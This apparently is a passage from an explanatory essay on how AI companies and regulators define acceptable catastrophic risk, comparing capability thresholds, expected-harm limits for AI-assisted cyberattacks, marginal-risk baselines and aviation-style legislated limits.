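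Officials can also compare policies without settling on one probability. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe a method from climate planning in which analysts test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them. They say its suitability for advanced AI is largely untested. They are more doubtful about cost-benefit analysis, which works poorly when uncertainty is great or harms are hard to quantify.

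### Capability thresholds

AI companies mostly avoid estimating the probability of a catastrophe. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, they agreed to name the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate precautions. Twelve companies have since published safety frameworks, most of which rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company promises to add safeguards or to stop. OpenAI, for example, has a "High" threshold for a model that can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself against a reasonably well-defended target.

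Judging a model by what it can do is practical, because a company can test that before release but can't observe the chance of a disaster. But the same ability can carry different risks. A model is less dangerous when only a few vetted customers can use it than when anyone can download it, and in both cases the danger grows if criminals get better organised. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this approach with American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's limits for nuclear power are also probabilities of harm.

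The frameworks contain very little of this kind. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. No company stated the risk it would tolerate as a severity combined with a probability. xAI named a harm of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI named thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's threshold is at least ten times higher in deaths and a hundred times higher in money, and neither company said how likely such a harm would have to be to become unacceptable.

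The scores measure written promises, so a company might behave better or worse than its framework. Low scores were also unsurprising in a young industry. But a missing probability is a serious gap, because no company can promise to make a harm impossible, and "unlikely" could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in a million.

### Limits on expected harm

Google DeepMind comes closest to an expected-value limit. Its threshold for cyberattacks applies when a model helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it gives no number. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to supply one. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the damage that would happen without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500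 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

Anterola and colleagues calculate that, on their central assumptions, a company with a capable enough model would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what open public access would give them to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year. They stress that many of their inputs are their own guesses. The $1 billion figure comes from a Californian law that uses it to define a catastrophe caused by a single incident, and nobody chose it as the most that AI may add to the world's yearly losses.

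Perhaps for these reasons, they propose that a company add its first extra safeguards when tests show that a model can sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, rather than at a dollar threshold. No model released before 2026 had done this. Two models released in April 2026 did, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too limited to set any numerical threshold. The calculation is still useful, because it shows that restricting access matters as much as the model's ability. But the first trigger is based on a visible change in what models can do, not on a finding that a certain level of harm is acceptable.

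### Compared with what?

Many companies assess how much danger a model adds to what already exists, rather than its total danger. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, another one may do little extra harm. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model that posed even a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described the same revision of its safety policy as setting stronger requirements for reducing severe risks. Stelling and colleagues found a similar clause in Anthropic's framework at the time, under which the company might lower its safeguards if another developer had proceeded without them.

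For one company deciding alone, this can be correct as a calculation of expected harm. But if every company reasons this way, many small increases can add up to a large one. Ten releases that each raise the danger by a tenth over the one before leave it at 2.6 times its original level. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their rivals' models. A fixed baseline, such as the risk in a particular year, would make the total increase visible. It would also let a company see when a rival's release had already used up most of the tolerable risk, which is a reason for more caution.

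### Who sets the limit?

For now, the companies decide how much risk is acceptable. The European Union's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI law, requires them to apply criteria for acceptable risk. They must leave a safety margin in case their tests miss something or their safeguards fail. But according to Ziosi and colleagues, the code accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate", as well as numbers. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the developer's own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. Anterola and colleagues find that no existing law enforces a limit common to all companies. A company can also work with two definitions of catastrophic risk. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, OpenAI's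 older framework may define the term differently.

Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had documented how it set its tolerance for risk, and almost none mentioned asking outsiders or the public. This matters more because an AI company's owners receive much of the profit from a release but bear only a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe, so even a perfectly rational company could accept far more risk than the public would. Jones makes this point in economic terms, writing that the laboratories' decisions have "huge externalities".

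In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures. A legislature could do the same for AI, perhaps after consulting panels of citizens and experts, as some researchers have proposed. It might decide, for instance, that no model may add more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills a hundred people. Engineers would then have to determine whether a given model meets the limit.

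At present, a company required by law to prove that its model was below a risk limit before releasing it would usually fail, and so would a regulator required to prove that the model was above the limit before stopping it. Until the evidence improves, a legislature's choice of who has to provide the proof would therefore affect which models are released more than its choice of limit.
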